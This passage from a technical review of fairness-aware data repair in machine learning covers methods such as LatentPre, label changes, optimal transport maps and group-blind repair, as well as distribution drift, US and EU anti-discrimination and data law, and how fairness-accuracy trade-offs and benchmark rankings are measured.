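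CausalPre still requires the user to classify every feature, and assumes the data contains the features the decision needs. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) presents LatentPre for cases where some of those features are missing. For example, a postcode may reflect racial segregation, but it may also show that an applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. A test score may reflect family wealth, and also a resilience that no column records.

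LatentPre adds a hidden category, L, to represent the useful part of such features.

1. It finds the inadmissible features that stay associated with the label after accounting for up to two other columns at a time.
2. It divides them into two sets that depend on each other as little as possible, and removes the remaining direct links between the sets.
3. It fits a model in which L influences both sets and the label, and is independent of S. The inadmissible features and S no longer influence the label directly.
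4. It alternates between estimating how likely each record is to belong to each state of L and re-estimating the model's probabilities.
5. It fills the dataset with values drawn from the fitted model and discards L.

The division in step 2 is needed because L is never observed. The two sets and the label provide three separate indications of it. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the number of states, the data almost always determine L's effects uniquely, except for how its states are named.

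The study compared LatentPre with Cap-MS, Cap-MF, OTClean and CausalPre, with the original data, and with data from which S and the inadmissible features had been dropped. It trained random forests and neural networks on repaired records and tested them on unrepaired ones. It reclassified useful features as inadmissible to imitate ambiguity, and deleted useful features to imitate absence. These changes affected one feature in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in Census-KDD, a larger census dataset.

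| Dataset | Records | Discrimination removed, ambiguous | AUC lost | Discrimination removed, absent | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 6,130 | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 196,130 | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

Discrimination is measured as the absolute value of the logarithm of Salimi and colleagues' odds ratio, rescaled so that 0 means no discrimination. The AUC and discrimination scores themselves appear almost entirely in plots. With ambiguous features on Census-KDD, LatentPre's AUC was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method. OTClean ran out of memory on Adult and Census-KDD, and Cap-MS took more than 24 hours on Census-KDD. LatentPre's longest run took 43 minutes.

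On the Adult dataset, allowing the hidden category L more than one state raised AUC by 14.7% with an ambiguous feature and 3.7% with a missing one. This is good evidence that L recovers predictive information, but weaker evidence that the information is legitimate, because the experiment hid features that the researchers had already classified as acceptable. Someone with a real postcode column doesn't know which part of its signal is acceptable.

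Zheng and colleagues tested whether L depended on sex or race and detected no dependence. But L isn't in the released data, so a model has to infer it from inadmissible features that also depend on S. For example, if wealth and resilience both raise test scores, a poor student with the same high score as a rich one is probably more resilient. A model without data on their backgrounds infers the same resilience for both, so its predictions keep part of the advantage of wealth. This may be one reason why some discrimination remained on every dataset, though Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result on COMPAS to the dataset's small size and the strong correlation between its useful and protected information.

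### Which group differences may remain

Supporters of conditional repair argue that it preserves relevant information. In the admissions example, by contrast, full repair recorded 60 people as applying to a department they hadn't chosen. Salimi and colleagues also consider demographic parity harmful in some cases, because on COMPAS the methods designed to achieve it led to unequal treatment of people with the same number of convictions and degree of charge.

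Deciding which features are admissible, however, is a moral judgement that can't be made from the data, as the methods' designers accept. Salimi and colleagues say that only users can classify the features, and Plečko and Meinshausen note that physical strength might be a fair criterion for a physical job but not for admission to an athletics training programme. The choice can vary even for the same dataset, COMPAS. Salimi and colleagues treated age and prior convictions as admissible, citing common practice. Five years later, Pirhadi and colleagues, with Salimi as a co-author, treated both as inadmissible and kept only the degree of the charge.

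A defender can reply that every approach involves this judgement, because full repair treats all features as inadmissible and using the data unaltered treats them all as admissible. Publishing the list of admissible features at least lets other people see and challenge the choice. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it doesn't address who writes the list. An employer that declares enough features admissible can satisfy conditional independence without changing anything.

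The causal assumptions are also open to challenge. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, note that complete causal graphs are rarely available. They adjust predictions instead of data, and require only that the groups' predictions have the same distribution at each level of underlying ability. But they have to assume that this ability can be inferred exactly from a person's features and group, which is a strong assumption when the features are themselves biased. Capuchin and OTClean need only a list of admissible features, not a graph.

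A repair made without a graph can be wrong. In another example from Salimi and colleagues, a college admits all its qualified applicants and no others, and half of each sex is qualified. More of the qualified women apply to one department, so it admits 80% of its women and 100% of its men, while the other admits 20% of its women and 44% of its men. The gaps within departments look like discrimination but come from where qualified people applied. If the user lists only department as admissible, a repair that makes the labels independent of everything else within departments would remove the effect of qualifications. The user can avoid this by listing qualifications as admissible, but only if the dataset records them.

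An admissible feature may itself result from discrimination. Women may avoid a department because it treats them badly, and prior convictions depend partly on whom the police arrest. Johndrow and Lum's evidence on drug arrests suggests that this is a serious problem for COMPAS, where a repair that keeps prior convictions also keeps the effects of unequal policing. Supporters can answer that the user should classify such a feature as inadmissible, but that also removes the legitimate signal that conditional repair was meant to keep.

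LatentPre is designed to separate the two parts of such a feature, but it assumes that the legitimate part is independent of the group. If serious past offending really is more common in one group, or local job losses affect one group more, the hidden category can't represent that difference, and someone still has to decide whether it should count.

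## Applying the repair to new records, and the protected attribute this requires

After an organisation trains a model on repaired data, it receives new records that have not been repaired. It can give these to the model as they are or repair them first. Most of the repairs described so far change the two groups' records differently, so repairing a new record requires knowing the person's group.

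The lender's postcodes from the first section show how much this choice matters. Applicants with southern postcodes repay more often in both the original and the altered data, so a model trained on either version learns to approve them. The table shows the approval rates if new applicants resemble the old ones, with the disadvantaged group's rate first.

| Training records | New records | Approval rates | Accuracy |
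|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20%, 80% | 67% |
| Repaired | Original | 20%, 80% | 67% |
| Original | Repaired | 50%, 50% | 57% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 50%, 50% | 57% |

Repairing only the training data does not guarantee equal approval rates across groups. A group's approval rate is the average of the model's predictions over the records it receives from that group, so the independence argument holds only if the features of those records are independent of S. The training records affect only which rule the model learns.

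In less extreme cases, a model trained on repaired data may rely less on proxies, which narrows the gap without closing it. This happened when Aïvodji and colleagues trained a model on altered Adult records and applied it to original ones.

### Zhang, Wu and Wu's case for changing only labels

*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) tests whether removing a gap from the training data also removes it from predictions. Zhang, Wu and Wu reduced every attribute in the Adult dataset to two values, fitted a causal model to the result, and treated that model as the true population. This let them calculate a classifier's exact gap in positive predictions between men and women. In that population, the share with a high income was 0.13 higher among men than among women.

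They generated 100 training sets of each of three sizes and trained decision trees on them. The two treatments were massaging, which switches the labels of borderline records, and feature repair, using Adler and colleagues' version of Feldman's method. In both cases they also adjusted the trained classifier with RandomFlip, which randomly reverses some predictions, with a probability that depends on the person's group. The table shows the average gap in predictions for new people, whose records were not repaired.

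| Training records | No treatment | Labels changed | Labels changed, classifier adjusted | Features repaired, classifier adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.139 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.130 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

After feature repair, the reported gap in the training data was 0.001 or less, but most of the original gap returned in the predictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, to guarantee equal predictions, a method that changes training data should change only the labels.

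Their argument starts from an identity. Let FP be the share of a group that the model wrongly approves and FN the share that it wrongly refuses. A group's approval rate is its base rate plus FP minus FN, so

gap in predictions = gap in labels + [ (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₀ − FN₀) ],

where the subscripts give the value of S. Zhang and colleagues call the term in square brackets the error bias. When the lender approves the south, it wrongly approves 80 of the 300 advantaged borrowers and wrongly refuses 20, and these numbers are reversed in the disadvantaged group. The error bias is therefore 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Adding the gap of 0.2 in the labels gives the gap of 0.6 in approvals.

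Equalising the labels removes only the first term. If the lender relabels 30 northern defaulters from the disadvantaged group as repaid and 30 southern repayers from the advantaged group as defaulted, both groups have a base rate of 50%. But 57% of southerners still have a positive label, against 43% of northerners, so the model still approves southerners and the gap is still 0.6. This is why Zhang and colleagues also adjust the classifier.

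They then prove that if the two terms nearly cancel on the relabelled training data, the gap for new people is probably small too. The proof assumes that new people's features follow the same distribution as the training features. Relabelling meets this condition because it doesn't change the features. Feature repair breaks it unless the same map is also applied to new records. With that done, full repair equalises the approval rates of any model without adjusting the classifier.

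The advice to change only labels therefore applies just to organisations that won't repair new records. Organisations usually leave new records unrepaired because they don't know each new person's group, but RandomFlip needs that information too. Without RandomFlip, relabelling left a gap of 0.061 to 0.068, above the limit of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues set. Neither treatment met the limit without using each new person's sex.

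Two details weaken the paper further. It defines the gap in the training data as a gap in labels, which feature repair can't change, so that figure should have stayed near 0.13 and the paper doesn't explain how it fell to 0.001. The guarantee is also very loose. If the learning algorithm can choose among H classifiers, the chance that the gap for new people exceeds the planned limit by more than t is at most

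4H² exp(−n₀n₁t²/n),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups and n is their total. With 10,000 records, two thirds of them from men, and t = 0.05, this bound is already above 1 when H is nine. A decision tree chooses among vastly more classifiers than that.

### Extending a transport map to unseen people

Even an organisation that knows everyone's group needs a rule for people who weren't in the original data. This is easy with one feature, because the organisation can find the new person's rank among the training records of their own group and look up the target value at that rank. With several features, an optimal transport plan specifies only where each training record goes, so it doesn't cover new people.

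De-Diego and colleagues extend the plan to every possible record in three steps. Let xᵢ be a training record and x̃ᵢ its repaired version.

1. They give each repaired version an offset ψᵢ and define its score for a record x as ⟨x, x̃ᵢ⟩ − ψᵢ, where the brackets mean multiplying the two records feature by feature and adding up. They choose the offsets so that each training record's own repaired version scores highest for it.
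2. They send a new record to the repaired version with the highest score.
3. They smooth the result, because the second step sends everyone in a region to the same point and jumps at the region's border.

If the disadvantaged group has two training records, with incomes of 20 and 40, the repair might move them to 29 and 49. After the second step, the border between them lies at 30, so a new person's income of 28 becomes 29, while an income of 32 becomes 49. Smoothing replaces this jump with a continuous rise. With one feature, the map never reverses the order of two people in the same group. With several features, it preserves a generalised version of that property.

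With 200 training records and 40 new records in each group, the extension took 0.17 seconds, while solving the transport problem again took 7.4 seconds.

In their German credit experiment, De-Diego and colleagues repaired the training records with the original plan and the test records with the extension. The table gives the average disparate impact ratio over ten splits of the data.

| Version of the map | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gradient boosting |
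|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Without smoothing | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| With smoothing | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Smoothing only for large credit amounts | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The ratios had standard deviations of about 0.1 across splits, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Smoothing also made the decision tree's ratio worse. The experiment repaired only the credit amount, so it provides little evidence of how well the extension works on several features.

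### Learning the repair on a small dataset

An organisation may hold a large archive of records without S but be able to collect S for only a small sample, for example through a voluntary survey of job applicants. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, learn a repair on such a sample, which they call research data, and apply it to the archive. They use a conditional repair, with level of education as the admissible feature.

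For each education level and each feature separately, the method works as follows.

1. It lays a grid of evenly spaced values across the feature's range and estimates each group's distribution on the grid, smoothing the observed values.
2. It finds the barycentre midway between the two groups and the best transport plan from each group to it.
3. To repair an archive record, it picks one of the two grid values on either side of the person's value, with the nearer one more likely. If the grid has points at 30 and 40 hours, a person who works 37 hours is treated as working 40 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3.
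4. It draws the repaired value at random from the destinations that the plan gives for that grid value.

The amount of computation needed to find the plan depends on the number of grid points, not the size of the archive. In simulations with an archive of 5,000 records, about 500 research records and 30 grid points were enough, and adding more barely improved the repair.

Langbridge and colleagues measured dependence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions by the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. They averaged the divergence over both directions, which gives zero only if the groups' distributions are identical. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, they learned the repair from 10,000 records and applied it to 35,222 others.

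| Feature | Research data, before | After | Archive, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.108 | 0.339 | 0.546 | 0.310 |
| Weekly hours | 2.700 | 0.532 | 1.311 | 0.367 |

In the archive, dependence on sex fell by 72% for hours but only 43% for age. These percentages are more informative than the scores, because in the simulation the measured scores before repair were between 6.3 and 7.5, while the true score under the paper's definition is 0.5 for each feature. The paper doesn't report how well a classifier could guess sex from the repaired archive, or how much the repair reduced predictive accuracy. Because the method treats each feature separately, it can't remove dependence carried by several features together.

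The method still needs S for every archive record, since each group has its own transport plan. Langbridge and colleagues acknowledge that archives usually lack S, and suggest estimating it, provided the errors are few. But an estimate based on a person's features adds no information about S to what those features already contain. Suppose the lender guesses that every northerner is disadvantaged and every southerner advantaged, which is right for 80% of people. The first section's repair moved 37.5% of disadvantaged northerners to the south and 37.5% of advantaged southerners to the north. If the lender applies that repair using guessed race, it moves 37.5% of all northerners to the south and 37.5% of all southerners to the north, regardless of their actual race.

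| Race used for the repair | Approval rates | Disparate impact ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 57% |
| Guessed from postcode | 42.5%, 57.5% | 0.74 | 54% |

The guesses about race make the outcome less equal and less accurate. Estimating race from separate information, such as names, could work better, but the lender would have to check the estimates against people whose race it knows.

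A random sample may also contain too few members of a small group to estimate their distribution. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) proposes collecting records for each group until new ones barely change the estimate. The number of records a group needs then depends on how complicated its distribution is, whatever its share of the population. If a group that makes up 2% of the population needs 200 records, a random sample would have to contain about 10,000 people. With this rule, researchers can avoid collecting S from most of those people if they can find members of the small group directly. They still have to choose how small a change counts as negligible.

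### Repair without anyone's group membership

Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, avoid using any individual's S. They apply the same random map to everyone, so two people with identical features have the same chances of each repaired value. If p(x̃ | x) is the probability that the map turns x into x̃, both groups end up with the same distribution when

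Σₓ p(x̃ | x) [ p(x | S = 0) − p(x | S = 1) ] = 0 for every x̃.

The condition involves only the two groups' overall distributions, which might come from a census. Among maps that satisfy it and produce a chosen target distribution, the method searches for the one that changes records least, with an entropy term to make the search easier. A solution always exists, because replacing each record with a random draw from the target satisfies the condition.

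That solution is useless for prediction, and the condition can force something close to it. In the example of three credit bands from the section on learned perturbations, the groups differ only in the low and high bands, by equal and opposite amounts, so the map must treat these two bands identically. People in the low band repay 20% of the time and people in the high band 80%, so the merged bands average 50%, the same as the medium band. Predictions are then right half the time. Matching ranks using each person's group would make them right about 67% of the time, compared with 71% before repair.

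A group-blind map can keep only the differences between records that are unrelated to the difference between the groups. A feature with many distinct values may have plenty of these, but if it has only two, like the lender's postcode, a full repair removes every difference between records in that feature.

A partial repair lets the groups' shares at each repaired value differ by up to a tolerance, Θ. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most half the sum of these tolerances. In the Adult experiment with race, the repaired features were education and hours, which have up to 80 combinations, so a tolerance of 0.001 keeps the distance below 0.04. This guarantees the four-fifths ratio for any model that uses only those two features and approves more than 16% of the disadvantaged group.

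Zhou and Mareček trained random forests on unrepaired records and repaired only the new ones. On Adult and COMPAS they report fairer predictions with a modest loss of accuracy, though they show the results only as graphs. Fairness on Adult improved less for sex than for race. For sex, they had repaired age and hours worked but not education, on which the model relied heavily. Repairing education instead of hours improved the result.

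These results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers calculated the groups' distributions from the S values in the dataset, so they didn't test what happens when the distributions come from elsewhere. The method also splits each person into weighted copies, and the researchers approved a person if the copies the model approved made up at least 5% of that person's total weight. The final decision is therefore a fixed function of the original features, which still depend on S, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee would cover a decision based on one copy drawn at random.

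The repair works only if the applicants from each group resemble that group in the wider population. Suppose the lender designs its map for the credit bands from census figures in which 30% of the disadvantaged group is in the medium band, but the share among disadvantaged applicants is 40%. The map keeps the medium band separate, so a model that approves only that band accepts 40% of disadvantaged applicants and 30% of the other group. Some countries don't have suitable figures. Zhou and Mareček give the example of France, whose census doesn't record race. Their method also handles only one protected attribute with two groups.

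### When the population changes

All these methods assume that the groups' distributions stay the same as in the data used to learn the map. If the distributions change, the repair can fail quickly. The table shows this for the invented SAT scores, where women originally averaged 550 and men averaged 400 with half the spread. The college keeps using the old map, with a cut-off of 625 on repaired scores.

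| Change in original scores | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Men gain 25 points | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Everyone loses 25 points | 1.2% | 0.6% |

If men gain 25 points, the old map overcompensates because it still adjusts their scores as if they were the lower-scoring group. In the last row, the exam has become harder by the same amount for everyone, but the groups' admission rates diverge because the map stretches differences between men and compresses differences between women. A loss of 25 points lowers a man's repaired score by 37.5 points and a woman's by 18.75.

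De-Diego and colleagues explicitly assume no drift. Langbridge and colleagues think they see drift in Adult, because dependence on sex before repair was about twice as high in the research data as in the archive. This evidence is doubtful because the research data also scored higher in their simulation, where both sets came from the same distribution. Estimating dependence from fewer records may give higher scores.

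To detect drift, an organisation has to collect S from a fresh sample from time to time, check whether the repaired features still hide it, and relearn the map if they don't. Even a method that needs no individual's S at deployment therefore needs some people's S indefinitely. (The section on theoretical limits covers an impossibility theorem about changed populations.)

### Changing records by group under US law

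US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bias Mitigation Methods* that disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact concerns neutral practices that significantly harm a protected group. Repair aims to prevent disparate impact, but repairing a new applicant's record by group can give two people with identical qualifications different decisions because of their race or sex, which looks like disparate treatment.

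Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Feldman and colleagues repaired the Ricci exam scores as a research exercise, but an employer that did the same to its own promotion exam scores would appear to break this rule.

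In the case behind that dataset, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of its firefighters' promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, despite the city's good intentions. An employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A poor disparate impact ratio would probably not be enough on its own, because an employer isn't liable if the test is job-related and necessary and no equally valid, less discriminatory alternative exists.

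The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. Repairing only the training data is arguably closer to this, because the finished model applies one rule to everyone and never receives S. *Ricci* doesn't settle the point, since the case didn't involve a trained model. If the argument is right, repairing only the training data is the legally safer option, but it gives no statistical guarantee.

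Lenders also face a legal obstacle. Zhou and Mareček quote the federal rule that bars creditors from requesting or collecting an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance with fair lending law. Mortgage lenders must record some of this information for monitoring, but this doesn't entitle them to use it in lending decisions.

Federal policy has weakened one reason for repairing data, the risk of disparate impact liability. An April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, aimed to eliminate this liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact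 from its rules on recipients of federal funding. The moves against the federal employment guidelines, described in the first section, followed in 2026.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII itself prohibits disparate impact in employment, so workers can still sue over it. The order leaves the ban on disparate treatment in place, so an organisation that alters records by group faces the same legal risk as before, but federal agencies put less pressure on it to reduce disparate impact.

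### Using sensitive data to correct bias under EU law

In the EU, an organisation needs a legal basis to process S before it can apply the repair. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a repair for either needs only the legal basis.

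Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must restrict access to the data, must not pass them to others, and must delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

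A provider could try to meet these conditions by collecting S for a small research dataset, learning a group-blind map from it and then deleting S. The conditions are much harder to meet when repairing every new applicant's record by group, because this requires S for as long as the system operates. The exception also refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data, which suggests that it doesn't cover the records of people the system is making decisions about.

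The exception covers providers, so a bank that buys a credit model and only uses it can't rely on the exception. In its *Digital Omnibus* on AI, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move the exception to a new Article 4a and extend it to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk.

An organisation that is allowed to process S may still be barred from treating people differently because of it. Waller and colleagues explain that most EU equality laws, like the UK's Equality Act 2010, prohibit direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The UK Act allows proportionate "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, but preferential treatment that doesn't meet the Act's criteria can be direct discrimination against everyone else. If a repair lowers a man's recorded experience because he is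 a man, and he misses an interview as a result, the employer would have to show that the adjustment was lawful positive action.

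## How the loss of utility is measured, and what comparisons have found

An organisation that is legally allowed to repair its data still has to decide whether the repaired data are useful enough, and the answer can depend on how it measures usefulness.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Most studies train a model on the repaired data and measure its accuracy, which is how often it predicts the label correctly. As with guesses of group membership, accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other. Oldfield and colleagues count 11,687 high earners among the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 76% of the time. On the German credit dataset, a model that approves every applicant is right 70% of the time.

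Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct predictions for each label. In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 applicants have a positive label, and a lender trains one model after repair A and another after repair B.

| | Repair A | Repair B | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label, approved | 60 | 150 | 0 |
| Positive label, refused | 140 | 50 | 200 |
| Negative label, approved | 20 | 160 | 0 |
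| Negative label, refused | 780 | 640 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.8% | 77.5% | 50% |

Repair A has higher accuracy than repair B, which is less accurate than refusing everyone. Repair B has clearly higher balanced accuracy. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, whereas balanced accuracy here counts a wrongly refused applicant four times as much as a wrongly approved one, because negative labels are four times as common as positive ones. Neither weighting is likely to match the lender's real costs.

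The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, because it measures only how well the model ranks people. The first two columns of the table could come from a single model with two different cut-offs and the same AUC. A good AUC therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions at the cut-off in use, and a difference in accuracy may come only from the choice of cut-off. Oldfield and colleagues therefore try every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. On the original Adult data, several fairness measures fluctuated considerably at middling cut-offs, so choosing a different cut-off could have reversed the result of a comparison.

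All three measures can also hide a loss that falls mainly on one group. Wang and colleagues reported the AUC separately for the group whose records they changed, which revealed the large drop for women on the Adult dataset.

### Closeness to the original data

People who publish a dataset may not know which label its users will predict. They can instead measure how far the repair moved the records, or how far the repaired distribution is from the original. *FairSHAP* (2025), which compares a new preprocessing method with the Disparate Impact Remover and CorrelationRemover, uses the Wasserstein distance between the original and adjusted data. It also reports a rate of adjustment for the training set.

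The size of a change is a poor guide to how much information it destroys. Suppose a column marks the 2% of borrowers who have been bankrupt. Shuffling this column at random would alter fewer than 4% of the records, but the column would no longer help predict repayment. Adding £1,000 to everyone's income would alter every record but destroy no information. Counting altered records especially overstates the loss from quantile repair, which changes almost every value of a continuous feature, even if only slightly.

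Distances between distributions have a different weakness, because they do not account for which record belongs to whom. They would not detect the random replacement of records that Calmon and colleagues' distortion limit is meant to prevent.

A repair can also look harmless on the task used to test it but make the data useless for another. In the earlier coin example, the repair that preserves X₂ is harmless for predicting a label equal to X₂ but leaves no information for predicting one equal to X₁. The best check is to test the repaired data on several labels that were not used in the repair. None of the comparisons below does this.

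### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows how much accuracy remains at each level of fairness. We can draw one for the lender in the first section by setting λ = 1 for the full repair, which changes the postcodes of 90 people in each group, and λ = 0.5 for a partial repair, which changes 45 in each.

| λ | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy with repair | Accuracy with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
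| 0 | 60 points | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 30 points | 62% | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | 57% | 50% |

In the last column, the lender leaves the data unchanged and decides a share λ of the cases by coin toss. This narrows the gap just as much, so a repair is worth having only if its curve lies above this one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes an earlier benchmark, Fairea, with a similar baseline that flips a model's decisions at random.

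Two methods are comparable only at the same level of fairness. One repair produced both an accuracy of 62% with a gap of 30 points and an accuracy of 57% with no gap, and these figures don't show which result is better. Defrance and colleagues therefore set a limit on unfairness first and report the best performance that each method achieves within it. Another approach is to look for the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

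Angelozzi and Arcolezi combine the two measures into a single score,

√( ½(1 − U)² + ½m² ),

where U is accuracy (or another measure of performance), m is the gap between groups, and lower scores are better. The formula makes ranking easy, but it fixes a rate of exchange. An accuracy of 80% with a gap of 20 points gets the same score as an accuracy of about 72% with no gap, and many users would not consider those equally good.

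The points on a curve also vary by chance, so a fair comparison requires repeating the whole procedure on many random splits into training and test records and reporting the spread. It also requires choosing λ on records not used in the final test, because picking the λ with the best test result makes a method look better than it is.

### Accuracy against biased labels

All these measures of prediction treat the recorded label as correct. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model that disagrees with them may be more accurate about what the labels were meant to record. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. Managers hired all 50 qualified applicants from the advantaged group but only 30 of the 50 from the disadvantaged group.

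| Model | Agreement with the managers | Correct about who is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 90% |
| Selects everyone qualified | 90% | 100% |

A researcher who had only the managers' decisions would report that fairness cost 10 points of accuracy.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran simulations in which they knew the fair labels. They added increasing amounts of two kinds of bias: label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong in a way that depends on the group, and selection bias, where the people in the dataset don't represent the population. They scored models on the fair and the biased data using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), fairness and accuracy rose together on fair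 test labels. Wick and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion that comes from testing on biased labels.

The simulations support the conclusion that fairness and accuracy can improve together, but only if the method suits the kind of bias in the data. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that Wick and colleagues acknowledge that every fairness method they tried failed under selection bias except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from unlabelled records. *How to be fair?* also finds that reweighing corrected selection bias but not label bias.

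In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) treat the available data as a distorted version of some ideal distributions. They prove that there are always ideal distributions for which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, though the same classifier can show a trade-off on the available data. This explains how a measured loss might not be real. But the proof doesn't show that the real world resembles these ideal distributions, and someone could equally propose a distribution in which the recorded labels are right.

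The practical objection to both arguments is that researchers seldom have unbiased labels to check against. In the hiring example, the managers' decisions would look the same if only 30 disadvantaged applicants had been qualified, and the model that selected 50 would then be making 20 mistakes. Lower agreement with biased labels is also not a good sign in itself, because a model that guesses at random agrees with them less too.

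Defrance and colleagues found one real dataset, covering 856 school pupils, with two sets of labels. One label is how people guessed that each pupil would perform, and the other is how the pupil did perform. When the researchers trained models on the guesses, the fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best conventional trade-offs did worse against the actual results. This is the most direct real-world support for Wick and colleagues' argument, but it comes from one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues accept that even the actual results probably contain some bias. They note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

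### How stable the rankings are

The designers of a method usually report that it does well, as Feldman and colleagues did for quantile repair on the Adult dataset and Zheng and colleagues did for LatentPre. Comparisons of many methods are a better guide, although their results differ a good deal.

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared Feldman and colleagues' repair with three methods that change how a model learns. One trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and adjusts the pair, another adds a penalty for unfairness to logistic regression, and the third limits the association between decisions and the group. For the repair method, they repaired the data before training each of four ordinary classifiers. They used the Adult, German credit and Ricci datasets and two versions of the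 Broward County data, one labelled by any re-arrest and the other by re-arrest for a violent crime. They ran each method on ten random splits of the data, using two thirds of the records for training.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and each method's results varied greatly between splits of the data. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the method that limits association seemed to balance fairness and accuracy best on average, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that Friedler and colleagues hesitate to recommend it. Three of the six researchers had helped design the repair, which makes their finding that no method was best more credible.

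Small choices in preparing the data also affected accuracy. A support vector machine trained on repaired data was consistently more accurate when race was recorded in two categories instead of several. Friedler and colleagues suspect that the repair preserves more information when each group is larger, which fits the earlier finding that the smallest group limits the number of quantile bins.

The largest recent comparison is by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*. They combined 44 datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods, including the Disparate Impact Remover, and an untreated logistic regression on each test case with five random splits, for 5,440 models in total.

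Many of the treatments changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01. Learned fair representations, adversarial training and a method that searches a grid of fairness penalties tended to rank well, but their rankings varied considerably between cases, and each of the seven methods did worse than others in some cases. The learned representations sometimes failed altogether, for instance by giving every record the same label. Simson and colleagues do not name the Remover among the methods that tended to rank well. Their standard data preparation may have put it at a disadvantage, because it turns each unordered categorical feature into a set of yes/no columns, which quantile repair handles badly.

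Simson and colleagues also trained random forests to predict, from a dataset's characteristics, how much each method would change the gap in equalised odds. For all seven methods, how well the other features predict S was influential in these predictions. This suggests that an organisation should measure the predictability of S in its own data before relying on any ranking of the methods.

### Feature repair against reweighting, label changes and thresholds

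Defrance and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They trained neural networks on several tasks from a US census survey, including a public health insurance task with 1.1 million records. The table gives accuracy on the insurance task for feature repair, label flipping, resampling and group-specific thresholds, which give each group its own cut-off after training. Without treatment, accuracy was 78.8%. The limit in the table is the largest allowed relative difference between any group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, so a limit of 0.75 lets a group's rate fall to a quarter of the overall rate.

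| Groups | Limit | Feature repair | Label flipping | Resampling | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.10 | 77.6% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| Combinations of attributes | 0.50 | not met | not met | not met | 78.3% |
| Combinations of attributes | 0.75 | 77.1% | not met | not met | 78.8% |
| Combinations of attributes | 1.00 | 77.6% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Each attribute separately | 0.30 | not met | not met | not met | 78.3% |
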